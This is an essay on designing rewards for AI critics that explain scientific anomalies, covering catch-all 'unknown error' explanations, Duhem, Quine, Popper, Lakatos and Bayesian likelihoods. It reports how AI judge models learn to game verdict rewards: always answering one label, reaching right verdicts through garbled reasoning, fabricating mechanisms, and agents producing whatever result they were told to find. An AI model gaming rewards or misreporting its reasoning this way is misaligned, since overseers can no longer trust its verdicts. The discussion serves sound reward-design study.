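# Unknown-error explanations and unfalsifiable debunking: what an AI critic should have to show before it is rewarded

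## The critic who can always blame an unknown error

In experimental science, an anomaly is a result that disagrees with what accepted theory and the known workings of the experiment predict. Occasionally an anomaly turns out to be a new effect, but more often it goes away. In 2016 two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, recorded more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. Hooper (2023), in *What Makes A Discovery?*, counts roughly 500 papers on the excess from the following months. The excess faded as more data came in. Looking for ordinary explanations is a large part of a physicist's job, and it is becoming part of the job of AI systems as they begin to search data for discoveries.

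One way to organise that job is to divide it among three parties. The claimant is the person or AI system that reports an anomaly and says it may be a real new effect. The critic is the person or AI system that tries to explain the anomaly by something ordinary, such as a miscalibrated clock or a bug in the analysis code. The judge, who may be a person, a panel or another model, decides whether the critic's explanation earns a reward. If the critic is an AI model in training, the reward is a number, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent, which may not be the kinds the judge wanted.

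This is a proposed reward design, and existing systems only resemble it. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the agents in Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin criticise one another under human oversight, but to improve a shared proposal. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) comes closest, proposing that AI agents suggest alternative explanations for a finding and run the checks most likely to break it. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and told both to keep to defensible methods. The first, told to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, found a small association (p = 0.0006). The second, told to find no association, found none (p = 0.855). The first result is an argument for having a critic, but the second is a warning that a critic can also produce the result it was told to find.

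### Ten pounds overnight

*2.3 Error*, a teaching page from the US government's Office of Research Integrity, uses bathroom scales to illustrate two kinds of measurement error. One scale reads a few pounds high or low at random, and another adds exactly ten pounds every time. The first has a random error, also called a statistical error. Averaging repeated readings reduces it. If single readings scatter by about 3 pounds, the average of a hundred scatters by about 0.3. The second has a systematic error, which shifts results in a consistent way and does not average out, so the average of a million readings would still be ten pounds too high. An owner who knows about the fault can subtract ten pounds, but the official vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the international committee JCGM, notes that a systematic error and its causes "can be known or unknown".

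The 750 GeV excess was probably a statistical fluctuation, so more data could remove it. An unknown systematic error may persist however much data the same apparatus collects, which makes it very convenient to blame.

Suppose a man weighs 180 pounds on Monday and the same scale shows 190 on Tuesday. The claimant reports that he gained ten pounds overnight. One critic replies that the scale's zero has slipped upwards by ten pounds. This is a named explanation, meaning a mundane explanation in which the critic specifies which part of the experiment or analysis failed and how. If it is right, the scale should show 10 with nobody on it and 60 with a 50-pound sack of flour. Another named explanation is that a weakened spring now exaggerates every weight by one part in eighteen. In that case, the empty scale should show 0 and the sack should read just under 53. Weighing the sack takes a minute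 and would show which explanation, if either, is right.

Another critic replies that there must be some error in the weighing, but gives no cause, size or consequence for it. This is a catch-all explanation. If the sack reads 50, the critic can say the error is intermittent. If a second scale also shows 190, the critic can say that scale may be wrong too, or that the floor slopes. The statement may be true, but the critic never has to withdraw it.

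### Why logic does not stop this

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained early in the twentieth century why such a reply is always available. The prediction that the scale would show 180 on Tuesday did not follow from human physiology alone. It also depended on auxiliary assumptions, the other things a prediction needs besides the theory under test. Here, the assumptions were that the zero was right, the floor was level and Monday's reading was sound. Write $T$ for the theory, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ for the auxiliary assumptions and $P$ for the prediction. The theory and the assumptions together imply $P$. If $P$ is false, then at least one of $T, A_1, \dots, A_n$ is false, but logic alone does not show which. Duhem wrote that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

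Duhem was writing about people defending a theory. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Duhem commented that the experiment refuted a group of assumptions as a whole, and that physicists who cared enough could have kept the particle theory and changed another assumption.

A critic of an anomaly can make the same move. The theory under threat is now the accepted one, and the auxiliary assumptions concern the claimant's apparatus and analysis. The claimant wants to give up $T$, while the critic keeps it and gives up one of the $A$'s, without having to say which. (Claimants can do this too. When a second laboratory fails to find the effect, the claimant can always suspect some unidentified fault in that laboratory.) Philosophers since Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, who extended the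 point to all knowledge, have argued about when such moves are reasonable. Logic alone never rules one out, which is a problem for a judge who must decide whether to reward it.

### Right 90 percent of the time

In an invented example, 90 of 100 claimed anomalies are mundane and 10 are real effects, so the base rate of mundane anomalies is 90 percent. The judge gives a critic one unit of reward for each verdict that later proves right. A critic that answers "unknown systematic error" every time earns 90 units without opening a logbook. It has added no information, because each anomaly is still 90 percent likely to be mundane, as it was before the critic answered.

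Suppose a second critic investigates each anomaly, and correctly dismisses 78 of the 90 mundane ones and passes 8 of the 10 real effects. With 86 correct verdicts, it earns less reward than the critic that did nothing, but it is far more useful. Of the 20 anomalies it passes as possibly real, 8 are real, so anyone who picks one of them for a follow-up experiment has a 40 percent chance of studying a real effect, instead of 10 percent.

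Something very similar happened in 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* counts 96.6 percent of them as correct. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* points out that he would have scored 98.2 percent by always forecasting "no tornado". But that policy would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley predicted.

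AI models can learn this policy in training without anyone suggesting it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and rewarded it for correct verdicts. When about 75 percent of the solutions in the training data were wrong, the model soon drifted towards calling everything false. The bias can also run the other way. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had training data with 70.2 percent of reasoning steps labelled "correct", and saw that a judge model could score well by mostly answering "correct". Even a mild imbalance hurt their larger model, which scored 47.9 on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution when about 56.5 percent of the labels were positive, compared with 60.5 when the labels were balanced.

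Both teams fixed the problem by training on equal numbers of right and wrong examples. This would only partly help a critic of anomalies, because it requires many anomalies that turned out to be real, and those are scarce. It would also improve only the critic's verdicts, not its explanations. The critic might become quite good at recognizing mundane anomalies and still attribute every one to "unknown systematic error", because the reward doesn't depend on the explanation. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that checks mathematical proofs. The reward depended only on the final verdict, so garbled reasoning that happened to reach the right verdict was still rewarded, and training could then reinforce it.

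### What a judge could ask for instead

If rewarding a critic for its verdicts encourages catch-all explanations, the judge can set conditions that an explanation must meet. There are three obvious candidates, and an old puzzle at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, illustrates them all.

In the 1990s, physicists used the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP), a ring 27 kilometres round, to measure the mass of a particle called the Z boson. They needed to know the beam's energy to about 1 MeV, but the magnetic field that steered the beam kept jittering and creeping upwards, except for a few hours in the middle of the night. Myers (2019) recalls in *The greatest lepton collider* that everybody had a pet theory, and that someone offered a bottle of champagne for a hint that solved the problem. The winner, who was from the Geneva public utility, suggested that trains were the cause.

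Specificity means saying which component failed, in which direction it pushed the result, and by how much. *The Influence of Train Leakage Currents on the LEP Dipole Field* (Bravin, Brun and colleagues, 1997) provides all three details. Electric current leaks from the rails of the Geneva–Lyon line and flows along the metal pipe that holds the beam. After a surge, the field of the surrounding magnets settles slightly higher, and only a larger surge will raise it again. Over a typical ten-hour run, the beam energy rises by a few MeV.

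An explanation is testable if some feasible check could refute it. Bravin and colleagues compared the voltage on the rails at a nearby station with the voltage along the beam pipe and the field in the magnets. A failure of the three to move together would have refuted the train explanation, but they did move together. The team later replayed a recording of the current through a piece of beam pipe inside a spare magnet, and the field changed in the same pattern. They adjusted the strength of the replayed current to match the original field changes, so this second check tested only the pattern of the changes, not their size. No such check could refute a catch-all explanation. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), which describes an AI discovery system, includes an instruction for deciding which rival accounts a new result has refuted. Under it, "an account that predicted nothing about this step is not refuted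 by it". This is logically sound, but it means that "some unknown error" would never be refuted.

A predicted signature is an observation that a named explanation implies, beyond the anomaly itself, and that would be unlikely if the explanation were false. One example is the record from 13 November 1995, when peaks in the rail voltage, the pipe voltage and the magnetic field coincided with the departure of the 16:50 high-speed train to Paris. That would have been a remarkable coincidence if the cause had been aeroplanes, as Myers suspected. The quiet hours at night are not a predicted signature, because they were part of the puzzle from the start and also fitted other explanations, including Myers's, since aeroplanes stop at night too.

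The aeroplane theory also shows why specificity alone is a weak condition. It was wrong, but a judge who rewarded any named cause would have rewarded it, because it named both a cause and a mechanism, some effect of planes on the electrical supply cables. It was even testable, to a degree. Myers sat in a car park in the Jura at two in the morning to watch for planes and found that they had stopped landing hours before.

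### Doubt that is right but cannot name the fault

Strict conditions can deny reward even to good physicists, who sometimes have good reason to use the catch-all explanation. An underground experiment called DAMA has reported a yearly rise and fall in its count of events, which its team attributes to dark matter, at a significance of 8.9 sigma (standard deviations; particle physicists usually require 5 for a discovery). Hooper reasons by elimination. The signal is much too strong to be a fluctuation, and other experiments that should have seen the same dark matter have not, which leaves "some unknown systematic issue, or some kind of measurement error". Hooper doesn't identify a faulty component or the size of the error, so a rule that demands specificity would give this explanation no reward. Yet it rests on evidence about this particular case, unlike the explanation of a critic that gives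 the same answer to everything.

General evidence also suggests that unidentified errors are common. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities and checked how often two measurements of the same quantity disagreed by more than 5 sigma. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, this should happen about six times in ten million. It happened 2.4 percent of the time in particle physics and 12 percent of the time in comparisons between laboratories. Bailey thinks such large disagreements usually reflect unexpected systematic effects. A critic therefore has good reason to distrust a 5-sigma anomaly before finding anything wrong with it, but that reason applies to nearly every measurement and is little help in deciding which anomalies to distrust most.

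A critic can commit to the size of an error without knowing its cause. For results in which systematic errors dominate, Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, passes on a suggestion from the physicist Bob Cousins to calculate how much larger those errors would have to be to bring the result down to 5 sigma, and then ask whether errors that large are plausible. Lyons notes that if a team has underestimated its systematic errors by a factor of two, a 5-sigma claim of this kind falls to 2.5 sigma. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least that strong if nothing new is there, becomes about 20,000 times larger.

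Rewarding only named causes also encourages critics to invent details. If a critic is 95 percent sure something went wrong and sees ten equally likely places where it might have, "I don't know which" earns nothing, while confidently picking one of the ten earns a reward nearly one time in ten, or more often if the judge is easy to impress. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that AI systems built to do science already fabricate explanations that contradict the numbers in their own output. A judge can catch that kind of fabrication by reading the critic's work closely, but needs an experiment to catch one that agrees with all the numbers.

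## Philosophical arguments about rescuing a theory with an added assumption

Duhem's examples include a catch-all explanation that physicists long accepted. The law that light travels in straight lines was about as secure as a law can be, since carpenters and surveyors relied on it every day. In the seventeenth century, Francesco Grimaldi observed diffraction, the slight spreading of light into places a straight ray could not reach. Duhem writes in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists abandoned the law only when they tired of "attributing to some cause of error" the effects Grimaldi had seen.

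Duhem thought that physics was especially open to this kind of rescue, because a physicist cannot read an instrument without trusting a theory of how it works. One of his examples is Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light, whose vibrations all lie in one plane. Franz Neumann had proposed a direction for the vibrations, which implied that a beam and its reflection, crossing at a photographic plate, would print dark and light bands. Wiener found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the kinetic energy of the vibration determines how bright the light is. Henri Poincaré showed that if the potential energy determines it instead, the missing bands no longer count against Neumann. This rescue is respectable because Poincaré said which assumption to give up and what to put in its place.

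Rescuing the theory and accepting Wiener's conclusion are both logically consistent, so Duhem needed another way to choose between them. He imagined two physicists facing the same failed prediction. One keeps the theory and adds corrections and causes of error, while the other rejects a basic principle. Neither can accuse the other of being illogical, but one of them may still be quite unreasonable. Duhem called the ability to recognize this "good sense". Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light for years by adding one correction after another. He gave up after Foucault's experiment, although he could have continued without contradicting himself.

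Duhem admits that good sense is vague and that it dawns on different people at different times, so it gives a judge little guidance. He adds that nothing disturbs it more than "passions and interests", and a critic rewarded for debunking has an interest by design. Duhem himself is a discouraging example. Gillies (1995) recounts in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that Duhem had argued that even Newton's law of gravity was provisional, but in 1915 dismissed Einstein's relativity as a product of the German mind's lack of sound judgement.

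### Keeping any statement, at a price

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) made the stronger claim that anyone can hold any statement true "come what may" by changing enough other beliefs. A man who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but walks down it and sees none, can keep his belief by "pleading hallucination" or, if necessary, by amending the laws of logic. Quine thought people naturally make the change that disturbs their other beliefs least, so he did not expect anyone to do this. But the same habit leads people facing an anomaly to the catch-all explanation, because accepting a fault in one apparatus disturbs their other beliefs far less than accepting a new law of physics. The habit is usually a good one, but it also kept Grimaldi's result unpublished.

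Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that Quine confused what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Laudan accepts that anyone can drop an inconvenient assumption and be left with something consistent with the data, but he thinks this is harmless. He finds no argument in Quine for the stronger claim that every theory, after suitable adjustments, has as much support from the evidence as any of its rivals. If that were true, it would be as reasonable to believe in fairies at the bottom of the garden as not to.

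He also points out that the critic's easy rescue drops an assumption that usually supported other conclusions. If a critic gives up the assumption that the bathroom scale was sound, and puts nothing in its place, he can dismiss Tuesday's awkward 190 pounds, but he also loses his reason for trusting Monday's 180 and every other weight anyone has read off that scale. In a large laboratory, hundreds of results that the critic has no wish to doubt may depend on the same clock or calibration. A critic who says "some unknown error" rarely mentions these results, and a judge could reasonably ask about them.

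Laudan distinguishes four relations that people conflate when they say a theory "fits" the evidence. The theory may be compatible with the evidence, imply it, explain it, or be supported by it. "There was some error in the weighing" is compatible with a reading of 190 but does not imply it, because an error could have produced any number. If the critic instead says "there was an error of exactly ten pounds", the reading follows, but only because the critic took the ten pounds from the reading, so the claim explains nothing. "The zero slipped upwards by ten pounds" implies the reading and would explain it, but it has almost no support until someone checks what the scale reads when empty.

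Quine's defenders have an answer to Laudan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine treats the principles of good reasoning that Laudan relies on as beliefs that people can also revise. This may be a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but it is less serious for a judge, who can publish the rule before any critic answers and refuse to revise it afterwards.

### Neptune and Vulcan

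In the nineteenth century one astronomer tried the same rescue twice, on two anomalies that looked much alike. It worked brilliantly once.

Uranus was not following its calculated path. William Herschel had discovered the planet in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times and mistaken it for a star, and no single orbit would fit both the old observations and the new ones. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of its motion, blamed the old observers. This mundane explanation, of the kind a critic might offer today, implied that the modern observations would keep agreeing with the tables. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, notes that they soon stopped agreeing. Other astronomers suggested a collision with a comet, a resisting medium and a massive moon, but the data ruled those out too. The two remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far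 from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

Urbain Le Verrier saw changing the law of gravity as a last resort, which puts him in the critic's position. On 31 August 1846 he published an orbit for the unseen planet. He put its mass at 1/9,300 of the Sun's and its longitude, as seen from the Sun at the start of 1847, at 326°32′. He added that a good telescope should show it as a disc about 3.3 arcseconds across (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). On 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin and asked him to look for it; *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) reprints the letter in translation. Galle received it on 23 September. That night he and his assistant Heinrich d'Arrest found a star that was missing from their new chart, and by the next night it had moved.

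Neptune was found at a longitude of 327°24′ (Laskar, 2017, *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*). Le Verrier's prediction was off by 52 arcminutes, less than two widths of the full Moon. A random guess along the zodiac would come that close about once in 200 tries, so the prediction was very useful.

Much of the rest was wrong. Le Verrier had put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36.15 times the Earth's, and had said that it could not be less than 35.04. The real figure is about 30. He gave a period of 217 years, when the planet takes about 165, and he made it roughly twice too heavy. In 1848 Jacques Babinet told the French Academy of Sciences that nobody still believed Neptune was the planet Le Verrier had calculated, and he proposed yet another planet to account for the difference. Le Verrier replied that the disturbances of Uranus fixed Neptune's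 direction well but its distance badly, because making a planet too heavy can compensate for putting it too far away. He was right. A rule that required every number to be correct would have denied him his reward. It makes more sense to test an explanation on the quantities that the evidence could determine.

It also matters that Le Verrier published his prediction before the discovery. John Couch Adams, working on the same problem in England, made fairly good estimates, but Krajnović writes that they ranged over more than 20 degrees and that Adams published none of them until after the discovery. According to *They Told The Story*, Le Verrier's error, as measured on the day of discovery, shrank from 2°21′ to 58′ over successive attempts, while Adams's grew from 1°44′ to 2°30′. François Arago, defending Le Verrier, insisted that only dated publications should count. Arago was partisan, but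 his rule is sensible for anyone who rewards predictions.

Le Verrier turned next to Mercury, whose perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, gradually shifts around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounted for about 527 arcseconds of this movement per century, but in 1859 Le Verrier found that he needed another 38. With that addition, his theory matched the recorded times of Mercury's passages across the Sun to within a second. He considered assuming that Venus was a tenth heavier, which would have supplied the 38 arcseconds but given the wrong rate for the slow change in the tilt of the Earth's axis. So he attributed the excess to "quelque action encore inconnue", some action still unknown.

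That was a catch-all, though about an unknown cause rather than an unknown error, and no telescope observation could have counted against it. But Le Verrier went on to suggest a planet inside Mercury's orbit, or perhaps a swarm of smaller bodies. When a country doctor named Lescarbault reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, Le Verrier went to his house unannounced to question him and came away convinced. The planet became known as Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) gives its expected mass as about 1/17 of Mercury's, its distance from the Sun as 0.14 of the Earth's, and the tilt of its orbit as about 12 degrees.

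By the standard formula for such disturbances, a body that light would account for less than one of the missing 38 arcseconds, so Vulcan would have needed dozens of companions. Astronomers should also have been able to see Vulcan, either crossing the Sun or shining near it during a total eclipse. Observers did report sightings, but none was confirmed. *Search for Intramercurial Bodies* records that the American astronomer C. D. Perrine searched at the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found nothing, which made any such bodies unlikely unless they were small and faint. *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013) reports that plates from the 1922 eclipse tightened the limit further.

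By then Einstein had removed the need for these bodies. The best measurement of the excess was Simon Newcomb's, 41.24 arcseconds per century with an uncertainty of 2.09, and Gillies gives the value that follows from general relativity as 42.89. Einstein did not have to adjust a hypothetical planet to get it. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) mentions that some opponents of relativity still promoted Vulcan. They could do so without contradiction, because they could always make the bodies smaller. But each time they did, they gave up a prediction that the next eclipse could have tested, and a planet small enough to escape every search is too light to cause the excess unless there are a great many like it.

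The failed searches counted against Vulcan because Le Verrier had said roughly where it should be and how heavy. If he had proposed only "some action still unknown", he would never have been wrong. He could not have known in 1846 or 1859 which of his two rescues would succeed, because both came from the same theory and method, and the success of Neptune gave him reason to expect Vulcan.

### What makes a rescue ad hoc

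Karl Popper's account is roughly that an assumption is ad hoc if someone adds it only to remove a conflict with the data and it has no independently testable consequences. Later philosophers have proposed other accounts, and the accounts give different answers when applied to the bathroom scale.

In his 1934 book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper accepted an added assumption only if it made the whole system of theory and assumptions easier to refute. Adding "the zero slipped upwards by ten pounds" does this, since the system now rules out every reading but 10 on an empty scale. Adding "some unknown error affects the scale" makes the system harder to refute, since it used to rule out a reading of 190 and now rules out no reading. A judge can apply this rule by reading what the critic wrote, without waiting for an experiment. But the rule is easy to satisfy. The aeroplane theory at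 CERN would have passed, and so would any explanation with an added prediction that is impractical to check.

Imre Lakatos, who taught alongside Popper at the London School of Economics, thought that a rescue could be ad hoc in three senses. First, it might predict nothing new. This is Popper's objection, and it is enough to reject the unknown-error explanation. Second, it might predict something new that no observation has yet confirmed. The slipped zero is unconfirmed until someone steps off the scale and checks the reading. Neptune was unconfirmed for 23 days, and Vulcan was never confirmed. Third, a rescue whose new prediction is confirmed might still be an arbitrary patch, unconnected to the ideas that guide the rest of the research. Suppose the critic says that the scale adds ten pounds on Tuesdays. Anyone can test this next week, and it might even hold for several Tuesdays, but nothing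 known about springs would lead anyone to expect it.

Lakatos also told a story that shows the risk of rewarding named explanations. A planet strays from its Newtonian path, so a physicist proposes that an unseen planet is responsible. Astronomers build a larger telescope and find nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each explanation is specific and testable, yet Newton's theory is no more at risk than if the physicist had said "something unknown" at the outset. A judge who rewarded each explanation as it was proposed would reward them all. Lakatos therefore preferred to assess the whole series, and he called a research programme degenerating when its added assumptions only accommodate facts after they are discovered.

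More recent philosophers judge a rescue by how well it coheres with everything else. Samuel Schindler argued in 2018 that a hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory it protects nor accepted background knowledge gives a reason to believe it. The slipped zero passes this test easily, because worn scales do slip. More surprisingly, "some unknown error" arguably passes too, because Bailey's survey of disagreeing measurements is a reason to believe it. Bayesian philosophers put a probability on such reasons, and error statisticians ask how severely the experimenters had tested for faults. Popper would reject "some unknown error" without looking at Bailey's figures.

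They disagree in the other direction about Asaph Hall's 1894 suggestion about Mercury. Newton's force of gravity falls off with the square of the distance. Hall noticed that if the exponent were 2.00000016 instead of 2, Mercury's perihelion would move by the right amount. Nobody had any reason to expect that number, so it looks ad hoc on a coherence account. Popper could hardly object, though, because the same exponent would also shift the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds per century, which astronomers could check. Within a decade, Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled it out.

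Coherence seems to deserve a good deal of weight in deciding what to believe, and a physicist who ignored it would waste years testing arbitrary assumptions. Making it a condition for reward is risky, because it depends on what the judge finds plausible, and a fluent critic can influence that. Lakatos's demand for a confirmed prediction is much harder to talk one's way around. Its drawback is the wait, which was a little over three weeks for Neptune and would have been 56 years for Mercury.

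### "There is an error somewhere"

The trouble with the catch-all also shows in its logical form. Let $E$ be the collection of everything that could have gone wrong in an experiment and its analysis. The catch-all explanation is

$$\exists e \in E:\ e \text{ produced the anomaly.}$$

In words, at least one member of $E$ is to blame. Popper called a statement strictly existential if it asserts that something exists without saying where or when, and he pointed out that such statements can be proved but never refuted. One white raven proves that white ravens exist, but no number of black ravens proves that they don't. Similarly, one loose cable with the right effect would prove the catch-all, but refuting it would require ruling out every member of $E$, and nobody has a complete list of them.

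The claimant who says that no error produced the result is making the opposite kind of statement,

$$\forall e \in E:\ e \text{ did not produce the anomaly,}$$

which a single loose cable would refute and no amount of checking can prove. In Popper's terms the claimant is the one taking the risk. (A claimant who says only that "some unknown new effect" is responsible has retreated to an existential statement too, and deserves no more credit for it than the critic.)

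A critic who cannot name the fault can still narrow $E$. "Something is wrong with this particular scale" is also an existential claim, but it covers only one object. If a second scale of a different make also shows 190 for the same man, the critic must either drop the claim or suppose that two scales failed independently by the same amount. Many useful doubts in science are of this intermediate kind. A physicist may suspect the electronics rather than the analysis without knowing which circuit is at fault, and someone can then test the suspicion by replacing the electronics.

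Without such limits, the critic can be rewarded for the catch-all with no risk of losing. If the judge rewards it at once, no later finding can justify taking the reward back. If the judge waits until someone finds the error, the critic who only said "somewhere" is rewarded for that person's work. The statement can still be true and reasonable to believe. When nine anomalies in ten are mundane, an unidentified error is the best guess about most of them. Le Verrier's "some action still unknown" was true in 1859, and anyone who believed it for the next 56 years was right. But astronomers could not learn from it where to point a telescope, or that a telescope was the wrong instrument.

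### Who has to prove what

Some people think a critic must provide evidence like anyone else, while others think the claimant must provide all of it. The idea that critics must provide some evidence is old. Duhem, describing the physiologist Claude Bernard's rules for experimenters, wrote that a physiologist who sees an unexpected movement may not blame "some secondary cause unless some special experiment has given evidence of this cause". He was thinking of an experimenter protecting a favourite theory, but the rule would apply equally to a critic of anomalies.

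The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who helped found the best-known American committee of sceptics in 1976 and left it soon afterwards, made the modern version of the argument in a 1987 essay, *On Pseudo-Skepticism*. He accepted that the claimant carries the burden of proof, and that the burden is heavier for a more extraordinary claim. A sceptic who says only that the claim is unproved has nothing to prove. But a critic who says that the result came from an artefact, meaning some fault in the procedure, is making a claim, and Truzzi thought the critic must support it by showing more than that the artefact is plausible.

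Truzzi was thinking of parapsychology, where people had been having this argument for decades. In 1975 Charles Honorton, one of its leading experimenters, published an article titled *Error Some Place!*, a play on the initials of extrasensory perception. His best-known experiments used the ganzfeld, German for a uniform field of view. A "receiver" relaxes with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and noise in the headphones, while a "sender" in another room concentrates on a picture. The receiver then looks at four pictures and tries to pick the one the sender saw. Guessing should succeed 25 percent of the time.

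Ray Hyman, a psychologist and prominent critic, published an assessment of 42 ganzfeld studies in 1985. He listed particular faults rather than appealing to an unknown error. These included poor randomisation and letting receivers choose among the same prints that the sender had handled, which might carry a smudge or a crease. He also reported that studies with certain faults tended to be more successful, as one would expect if the faults were producing the hits. Honorton rated the studies himself and found no such connection. He also counted 12 significant results among the 28 studies that had reported direct hits, where one or two would be expected by chance.

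In 1986 Hyman and Honorton published a joint statement. They agreed that selective reporting and repeated analysis could not reasonably explain the overall effect, but still disagreed about whether it was evidence for anything psychic. They also agreed on stricter procedures for future experiments. Because Hyman had specified the faults he saw, Honorton could design experiments without them, and he did, using a computer to choose and play the targets. Those experiments had a hit rate of about 32 percent. Hyman noticed that receivers did no better than chance the first time a video clip served as the target, but improved when the same clip was used again. He suspected a flaw in the equipment, while Honorton's co-author Daryl Bem suggested that the pattern might be another peculiarity of psychic ability.

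Hyman's position became harder to defend, or at least to test, in 1995. The US government had commissioned a review of its research on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe distant places. Hyman wrote that the recent experiments seemed well designed and that he could not suggest what was wrong with them, but he still refused to accept the result. He argued that no experimenter can control for flaws that nobody has discovered yet, and that earlier generations of parapsychologists had also produced evidence that looked sound until someone found a flaw. The statistician Jessica Utts, who reviewed the same work, thought the effect was established by the standards of other sciences.

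Hyman has a strong reply to arguments like Truzzi's. The claimant built the apparatus, knows its weaknesses and can run the checks, while the critic often has only the published paper. If critics had to find the fault before anyone could withhold belief, we would have to accept every badly documented experiment by default, and worse documentation would make a claim safer. But Hyman's reply would also require claimants to exclude undiscovered flaws, which they could never finish doing, because any experiment might have some.

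Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate being entitled to doubt a claim from being entitled to a reward for explaining it. Formal debates assign the burden of proof by rule, but elsewhere it seems fair to place it on whoever is asking for something. The claimant asks everyone to accept a new effect, and so must first address the likely errors. In 1995 Hyman asked only to remain unconvinced, which he could do without naming a flaw. A critic that seeks a reward for explaining an anomaly is asking for something, so Truzzi's rule applies to it even if the claimant has proved nothing.

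In 1991 Hyman also wrote that if independent laboratories could obtain Honorton's results, with the same internal patterns and equally strict methods, parapsychology might have found its effect after all. A general doubt is much more respectable when the critic says, as Hyman did, what would make him stop looking for an error he cannot identify. Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman pooled 30 later ganzfeld studies in 1999 and found no significant effect, though some parapsychologists objected to the choice of studies.

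## What probability theory says about an unspecified error

Hyman believed in an error that he could not identify, and probability theory allows this. Anyone may assign a probability to "there is an error somewhere", and the record of past experiments may justify a high one. But revising that probability after an anomaly also requires an estimate of how likely the anomaly would be if there were an error, which the catch-all explanation does not supply.

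Bayes' rule shows where the number goes. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two rival explanations and $e$ the evidence. In its odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid e)}{P(H_2\mid e)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(e\mid H_1)}{P(e\mid H_2)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities before the evidence came in. The second is the likelihood ratio, where an explanation's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. Suppose the man with the bathroom scale thinks a sound scale is four times as probable as one whose zero has slipped by ten pounds. He steps off, and the empty scale shows 10. A slipped zero would give that reading perhaps 90 percent of the time and a sound scale 1 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 90. The odds go from 4 to 1 against the slipped zero to 22.5 to 1 in its favour.

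If the alternative to the scale being sound is "some unknown error", the man can still state prior odds. But he cannot work out how often such an error would make an empty scale show 10, because the explanation doesn't imply anything about readings.

Philosophers call this the problem of the catch-all hypothesis, which is the hypothesis that every hypothesis on the list is false. Probabilities must add up to one, so the catch-all needs a prior probability, but its likelihood is an average over hypotheses that nobody has thought of. A critic's catch-all explanation covers only undiscovered errors, but it has the same problem. In 1970 Abner Shimony advised scientists to give the hypotheses under discussion fairly low priors, so that a good deal of probability remained for the ones still to come, as Mayo (1997) explains in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*. His advice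 is suitably modest, but it helps only with the catch-all's prior and not with its likelihood.

Wesley Salmon thought in 1990 that nobody could say how probable the evidence is under the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the named explanations is true, since that would mean predicting the future course of science. He suggested comparing only the named hypotheses with one another. The odds form of Bayes' rule allows this, because the catch-all drops out of the ratio. A scientist who does this learns which of two explanations is better, but not whether either is any good. John Earman, writing in 1992, worried about new hypotheses. If each one takes its prior from the catch-all's share, the priors become so small that later hypotheses have little chance of success. He concluded that new ideas force people to revise their probabilities in ways that Bayes' rule does not govern.

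A judge can draw on both Shimony and Salmon by assigning a large probability to "some unknown error" but not counting an anomaly as evidence for it until the critic states how probable the anomaly would be if there were such an error.

### Sixty nanoseconds

An invented example shows how much the likelihood matters. A particle arrives 60 nanoseconds (ns) earlier than theory allows, with an uncertainty of 10 ns. (A real neutrino anomaly was this size.) One critic suspects a cable. Without using the 60 ns figure, she measures the cable's delay and calculates that it would make particles seem to arrive 65 ns early, give or take 10 ns.

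If she is right, the anomaly should be near 65 ns, but both her measurement and the claimant's may be off. D'Agostini and Raso (2000), in *Uncertainties due to imperfect knowledge of systematic effects*, derive the usual rule for this case by averaging over every value the unknown offset might have. When both uncertainties follow bell curves, the result is another bell curve, whose width is the square root of the sum of the squares. Here that is $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx 14.1$ ns. The probability density at 60 ns, meaning the probability per nanosecond, is

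$$\frac{1}{14.1\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(60-65)^2}{2\times 14.1^2}\right)\approx 0.0265.$$

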